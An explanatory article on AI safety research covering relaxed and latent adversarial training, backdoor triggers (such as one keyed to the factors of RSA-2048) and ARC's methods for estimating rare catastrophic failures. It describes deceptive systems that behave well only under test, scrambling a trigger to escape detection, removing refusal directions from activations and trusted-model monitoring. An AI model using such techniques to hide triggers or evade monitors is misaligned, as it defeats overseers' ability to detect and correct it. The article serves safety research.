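Take a building with 33 flats and three heaters in each. A controller never lets two heaters in the same flat run at once, and the main fuse blows if more than 60 heaters are on. The heaters have 2^99 combinations of on and off, or about 6 × 10^29, so nobody could list them all. Now also let the adversary turn heaters partly on, to any level between 0 and 1, as long as the levels of any two heaters in a flat add up to at most 1. Each flat has three such pairs, which gives 99 inequalities for the building. Every heater appears in two of them, so adding them all up gives

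2 × (total level) ≤ 99.

The total is therefore at most 49.5, and the fuse is safe. The proof takes 99 short lines instead of 2^99.

The extra attacks can also make a safe system look unsafe. If the fuse blows at anything above 40 heaters, it is safe in reality, because at most one heater per flat can be on, or 33 in total. But the adversary can set every heater to one half and reach 49.5. Adding up these inequalities can't prove that the fuse is safe, because such a proof would also have to rule out the half-on heaters.

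Other proof methods allow the adversary other extra attacks. In interval bound propagation, the adversary can give the same input two values at once. In sum-of-squares proofs, it can use a "pseudodistribution", a set of averages that pass certain consistency checks even though no real distribution has them.

Christiano hoped that this view would help when nobody can write down the property to prove. Engineers could extend a judge that recognizes catastrophes to cover the adversary's extra attacks, then train the system against an adversary that uses them. But somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe in a situation that can't happen. This is easy for heaters, because their levels add up in the same way whether or not they are whole numbers. A judge trained on real conversations, however, might not give sensible verdicts on a pseudodistribution of conversations. Christiano didn't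 consider this approach satisfactory on its own and thought engineers would have to combine it with others.

### Changing internal states

An adversary can also change the network's internal state directly instead of finding an input. A system that changes its behavior only when given the factors of RSA-2048 must somehow check for them internally. The adversary can't produce the factors, but it may be able to set the result of that check to what it would be if they were present.

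*Latent adversarial training*, which an AI safety researcher proposed under that name in 2022, uses this idea. The word "latent" refers to the network's *activations*, the numbers that it computes between input and output. Write h_θ for the layers up to some point in the network and g_θ for the rest. Training then solves

minimize over θ: E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y) ].

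This is the formula for ordinary adversarial training, except that the change δ applies to the activations h_θ(x) instead of the input x. S is now the set of changes the adversary may make to the activations. The adversary can search for harmful changes as before.

Without limits, the adversary would always win. If engineers want a language model never to write the word "kill", an adversary with access to the last layer can directly make the model write it. The proposal therefore bars the adversary from changing the last few layers, lets it change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, and limits the size of each change. Engineers would adjust these limits by experiment and could relax them as the system became more robust. The proposal also recommends a simple adversary, because a complex one might develop aims of its own.

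Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on image classification, text classification and text generation. Some of the networks had planted *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen kind of bad behaviour, and the training didn't use those triggers. Latent adversarial training usually did better than adversarial training on inputs, both against unfamiliar attacks and on ordinary data.

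In those experiments, the adversary tried to make the network do badly at its normal task in any way it could. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, also in 2024, gave the adversary a specific aim, such as making a language model comply with a harmful request, and trained the model to refuse despite the altered activations. This worked better than a strong earlier defence against prompts designed to get around refusals, and took orders of magnitude less computation. It also helped to remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and to remove unwanted knowledge so that the model had more difficulty relearning it.

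In 2025, Alexandra Abbas and colleagues compared the activations of Llama 2 7B on harmful and harmless requests. After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences, a much larger share than after other kinds of safety training. An attacker with access to the model's internals can suppress its refusals by removing such a direction from its activations. The model resisted directions computed from other models better than before, but it was more vulnerable to directions computed from its own activations. The defended Go programs were likewise weaker against an attack made for them than against attacks made for other systems.

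These results are encouraging for triggers that engineers don't know about, but they are weaker evidence about a system that hides its trigger. The researchers planted the backdoors, and the networks had no incentive to hide them. A network could scramble its check for the factors of RSA-2048 across many activations, so that no small change to them would imitate a positive result. Inspecting the network might not reveal the check either, because telling whether two circuits compute the same function is very hard in general. One reader asked whether latent adversarial training would itself encourage such scrambling. Another replied that this was unlikely, because a network would have to represent and control its own activations.

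### How much freedom to give the adversary

Relaxed adversarial training works only if the adversary has enough freedom to expose bad systems but not enough to defeat good ones, and there may be no level of freedom that meets both conditions.

Suppose a controller should open a fire exit during a fire and keep it locked otherwise. One internal number, f, is 1 in a fire and 0 otherwise. Another, r, is 1 if someone shows a camera the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. The door opens when 10f + 10r is above 5, so anyone with the factors can open it. The adversary may change f or r, but not both, by up to some limit.

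| Limit | Highest total from changing r, with no fire | Is the trigger exposed? | Can a controller that uses only f pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 6 | Yes | No |

At a limit of 0.6, the adversary can raise f to 0.6 when there is no fire and lower it to 0.4 when there is one. No rule based on f can then be right in both cases, so even an honest controller fails. This failure occurs at exactly the limits above 0.5, which are also the only limits that expose the trigger.

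Training could fix this by making the network represent fires with larger numbers. If f were 3 in a fire instead of 1, an honest controller could easily withstand changes of 0.6. But a network could represent its trigger with larger numbers too. If r were 3 when the factors appeared, and the network gave it a third of its former weight, its behaviour would stay the same, but a change of 0.6 would raise the total only to 2. A limit on the size of changes therefore means little unless engineers also control the scale of the activations.

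The adversary can also mistake useful knowledge for a bad aim. For example, a program that guards a computer network has to predict what an intruder would do. If the adversary connected this prediction to the program's own actions, the program would behave like an intruder, even though it would never do so by itself.

Descriptions raise the same difficulty. One possible description is "the sensors falsely report a fire, and nothing else reveals the mistake". Any useful controller opens the door in that case, so a judge who considers this unacceptable will reject them all. If engineers allow only descriptions for which they can produce an example, they avoid rejecting these controllers but miss the RSA-2048 trigger.

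Hubinger's penalty weights each description by its probability, so it doesn't need a sharp line between permitted and forbidden descriptions. If an undetectable false report has a probability of 10⁻⁹, it adds very little to the penalty of an honest controller. The outcome depends on the probabilities the overseer assigns. An overseer that assigns false reports a probability of one in a thousand will reject every useful controller, and one that is too sure nobody will ever publish the factors will approve the controller with the trigger.

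## Bounding the probability of failure instead of excluding it

Hubinger's penalty needs an overseer that can say how likely a system is to fail. If anyone could calculate that probability, engineers could stop demanding that no input causes a failure and demand only that failures be improbable enough. Let D be a distribution of inputs, M(x) the system's output on input x, and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The weaker demand is

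P(C(M(x)) = 1, for x drawn from D) ≤ δ,

where engineers choose the limit δ. A system can meet this demand even if premise 2 is true of it, because D may almost never produce the inputs on which it fails.

The right δ depends on the stakes and on how often people use the system. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, δ has to be about 10⁻¹¹. The limit also means little if D describes actual use poorly. If no input is more than K times as likely in use as under D, the probability of failure in use is at most K·δ. An attacker who knows a failing input can send it every time, which makes K enormous. To address this, D can instead describe the attacker's search, including its random choices, so that δ limits the probability that the search succeeds.

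### What a million clean tests show

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw inputs from D and count the failures. But if a system fails on one input in ten million, a million tests will find no failures about 90% of the time, while a billion uses will produce about 100.

Now suppose that nobody knows the failure rate p, and that an engineer starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability of each rate is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging over these rates, the chance of at least one failure in m further independent uses is

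m / (n + m + 1).

| Further uses after a million clean tests | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% |

To bring the last figure down to 1%, the engineer would need about 99 billion clean tests.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. Another engineer might give even odds that the system never fails, and spread the rest evenly over all possible failure rates. After the same million tests, this engineer would put the chance of a failure in a billion uses at about one in a million. The tests can't settle the disagreement, because a system that never fails and one that fails once in ten billion inputs would almost certainly both pass. Without any starting assumption, a million clean tests rule out only failure rates above about three in a million, at 95% confidence. A rate just below that would mean about 3,000 failures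 in a billion uses.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the year 2032 as an example of a trigger, and tests can't reveal that trigger if no test input suggests that year.

### Estimating from structure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate such probabilities without finding any failing input. Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 internal quantities are too large at once. If each is too large on one input in a hundred, and they vary independently, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Testing could not measure a probability that small, but someone who understood the detector could calculate it from 20 easy measurements.

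A small logical formula shows both the method and its weakness:

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

Each of the five variables is true or false, which gives 32 combinations. Each clause is false for one in eight of them. The whole formula is true for 20 of the 32, a probability of 0.625. If the clauses were independent, the probability would be (7/8)³, or 0.670.

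The estimate is too high because the clauses share variables. For example, the first clause is false only if x3 is true, and the second only if x3 is false, so they can't both be false. The same holds for the other two pairs. The three ways of failing therefore never overlap, and their probabilities add up to exactly 3/8. Someone who notices this gets the right answer without trying any combinations. The centre also describes a refinement that treats the clauses as independent once the number of true variables is fixed, but for this formula it still gives 0.670.

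For a neural network, the simplest version of the proposal works layer by layer:

1. Describe the inputs by a multivariate bell curve, which records the average of every value and how each pair of values varies together.
2. Work out the averages and covariances that the next layer's values would have if this description were exact.
3. Describe that layer by the bell curve with those averages and covariances.
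4. Repeat until the output, then read off the probability of a catastrophe.

The centre considers this framework fundamentally flawed, because each step discards information about how the network computed its values. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next computes h(x) again and checks that the two results match. The results always match, but if h is too complicated for the estimator to analyse, it treats them as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

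However, the estimates may not have to be very accurate. The centre argues that an honest system almost never causes a catastrophe by accident, whereas a deceptive system that behaves well only when tested will sometimes mistake a test for real use. If the deceptive system makes that mistake once in a trillion tests, while an honest system would cause a catastrophe once in 10³⁰, an estimator that is wrong by a factor of a thousand can still tell them apart.

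All of this assumes a detector that catches catastrophes and doesn't prevent a system from being useful without triggering it. The centre doesn't yet know how to build one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each of the stronger system's actions. The trusted system would have more time than the stronger one had, and could question it. If adversarial inputs fool this detector more often than a deceptive system reveals its deception, the estimates can't distinguish honest systems from deceptive ones.

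### Rare words from small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods on a task with known answers. They used language models with one, two or four layers. Each model always output its highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word), so only the input was random. The input came from one of eight sources, such as random English words or fragments of computer code.

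For each source and model, the researchers chose up to 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. An engineer could sample so that half the prompts contain the word. Such prompts are then 500,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so each failure counts as 0.000002 of a failure. If 10 of 100 prompts cause a failure, the estimate is 10 × 0.000002 / 100,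 or two in ten million. One of Wu and Hilton's versions changes the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that raise the target token's score.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the network's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, so 65,536 real states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

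The table gives each method's average loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so a perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
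| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its best score on the largest model was about what an engineer would get by always guessing ten times too high. The researchers also adjusted every method's raw estimates using tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and engineers have no known probabilities of catastrophes with which to do the same. Recombining internal states improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests that the two parts aren't really independent.

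Wu and Hilton still prefer to work on extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs. They imagine a model that hashes its input with SHA-256. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a good estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas training it to lower an extrapolated estimate could remove failures that no search would find.

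### The chance of a harmful answer to one question

Language models in everyday use choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this risk. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given input. Wu and Hilton's models always answer the same input in the same way, and their probabilities are about which inputs arrive. To get the overall risk, engineers would need both, since it is

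the sum over all x of D(x) · P(harmful answer to x).

Angell's group put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The requests contained no tricks to get around the refusals.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully when the model always takes the likeliest token | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
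| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling ten thousand replies to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling here too. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then blended this version with the original. They sampled replies from the blend and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the blend. The results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

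Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without designing them to trick the model being tested. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 0.0015 in the worst rewording, 300 million times as high. The lower figure has not been independently checked, because 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to confirm a probability that small. It may also be too low, because the unsafe model might rarely produce some kinds of harmful answer that the original can give. Even so, the results suggest that a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

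Estimates of the probability of harm for many questions can still support a forecast. If a share F of questions have a probability of harm no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, that is 63%. The researchers used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests. Forecasting for new kinds of request would be harder. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and relies on another language model to classify answers as harmful.

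### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set itself a clearer target, which was to do at least as well as random sampling without sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the underlying conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. It says that for every kind of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's parameters a short explanation of its structure, such that the estimator

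- takes no longer than running the network on N random inputs, up to a constant factor;
- has a mean squared error no larger than the average of those N outputs would have;
- works *mechanistically*, by deducing the answer from the network's structure.

This has to hold for every N. An explanation is short if its length is at most proportional to the number of parameters. People don't have to understand it, because only the estimator has to use it.

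The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its output is always 0. Someone then tries 100 of the 2^20 possible input combinations, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method estimates the average output at about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information about the network gives 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because nothing in its analysis implies that the other combinations behave like those 100. If the output really is always 1, the centre expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator needs to be given.

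To rule out explanations that just state the average, the full version of the principle divides the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are far too many contexts for a short explanation to list the average for each one.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the principle is therefore that, for any algorithm that trains a network, another algorithm can monitor the training and build the explanation in about the same time. Producing a network that engineers could analyse would then take roughly twice as much computation. The centre aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some have no structure to exploit, but it expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have plenty of structure.

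By late 2025, the centre had methods that met this standard for some quantities in randomly generated problems. These included the probability that a random point lies on the right side of each of many randomly placed planes, the share of combinations of true and false values that make a random logical formula true, and the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries.

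### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues gave the first full result for neural networks in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its values by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve. The task is to calculate one particular network's average output over these inputs from its weights.

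A single unit shows why this might be possible. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. It takes roughly 340,000 random samples to estimate that average to within about 0.001.

Deeper in a network, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The researchers describe them by their *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the covariances, and those of order three and above measure departures from a bell curve. Their algorithm estimates each layer's cumulants, up to some order K, from those of the previous layer. For a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

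For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster once the network's width, n, is large enough. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers and values of ε² at most on the order of 1/n². In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to become less efficient than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer than sampling to run, because the researchers haven't optimized them for real hardware.

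The algorithm's advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers changed the last layer so that the average output became the probability that a certain value exceeds 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples need, the algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm remained more accurate than the other methods for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

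The estimates can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by lowering an estimate of the difference between them, without running either network on any input. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. If the method extended to realistic networks, it could teach a system to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred during training.

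That is a long way off. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the centre's plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. Training makes particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops these. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training so that the estimator keeps the important ones. Even the base case is incomplete, because the methods "break down as the depth grows", according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest invites outsiders to improve the methods, and Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes.

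### Estimates that nobody can check

Complexity theory rules out accurate estimates in general. Calculating the average of a function is at least NP-hard, even when a computer can evaluate the function quickly. Suppose a system fails whenever its input makes a certain logical formula true. If the formula has 100 clauses, each with three different variables and random negations, it is true on average for (7/8)^100 of all inputs, or about 1.6 in a million. But some of these formulas may not be true for any input, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which.

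The Alignment Research Center replies that 1.6 in a million is still a sensible estimate if someone picked the formula at random, but a bad one if training selected the formula for being true unusually often. Training must have used some information to make that selection, and an estimator that follows the training process could use it too. The centre therefore wants estimates that take into account all the information available to the system or its training process, even if they aren't accurate in an absolute sense.

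Such an estimate can be lower than the true failure rate, so it isn't a bound. Suppose a system is equally likely to never fail or to fail on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can tell which. The best estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N), although the true rate is either 0 or 1/N. An engineer who relies on many such estimates will be right on average, but a certificate would have to hold for the particular system being certified.

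David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the centre, has raised more practical objections in essays that Hilton (2025) recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One is that an estimate of the probability of failure can be far too low if it misses correlations in the world. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property turns up in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write one kind of bad prompt may tend to write the others. If 1% of the extremely unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, 250,000 times as high. The sample would probably contain no prompt with all three properties, so it wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would the model's internals if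 the model had never learned of the correlation.

The centre again answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi accepts this for a model that is planning a catastrophe, which must have some idea of when its chance will come. This answer helps less with ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually has no idea how often people will provoke it. Matolcsi also spent a year at the centre without finding out exactly what it means for training to "know" a probability. And if the aim is to extract a belief that a scheming model holds explicitly, tracking distributions through its layers seems the wrong method, because the relevant belief lies in one episode of planning.

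Another objection is that D may miss the input that triggers the failure. Suppose a system misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. If D produces random 1,024-bit numbers, it hits one of the two factors with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. A perfect estimator would return that figure, which is too small to affect training. The centre concedes this and hopes to give the estimator the system's own expectations about future inputs, so that D will include the factors if the system expects somebody to publish them. Nobody has shown how to do this.

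Matolcsi thinks the estimates are more promising as a training signal than as true probabilities. This would be relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary proposes distributions of inputs. But the adversary would have to describe realistic distributions without being able to identify a single input that causes failure. The model could also learn to exploit flaws in the estimate it is trained against, as happens with learned judges.

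Matolcsi's most worrying objection was that the methods might not work at all. In 2025 the centre's main experimental evidence was Wu and Hilton's comparison, in which its preferred approach performed worse than importance sampling. Matolcsi asked how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the reader. ChatGPT could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways.

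The Alignment Research Center has since answered part of this. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, points out that Matolcsi wrote before much of the current programme existed. In a comment on one of the essays, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to the centre wrote that it had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025. The result on random networks shows that a mechanistic method can beat ordinary sampling on rare events. It doesn't address the objections about correlations and missing inputs, because those experiments used uncorrelated inputs from a known bell curve.

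### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. The plan is to find explanations of how powerful networks work while they are being trained, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and train against those predictions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the network, and he gives this less than even odds.

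Christiano estimates a 10% or so chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If the approach is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

When a reader asked what success would look like for a chess program, Christiano replied that an explanation should predict how often the program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, the predicted chance of winning should fall in those positions, even though the explanation would never use the word "trying". He wrote that the centre can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and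 that it would regard success on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that includes one with 432 parameters, as a huge milestone.
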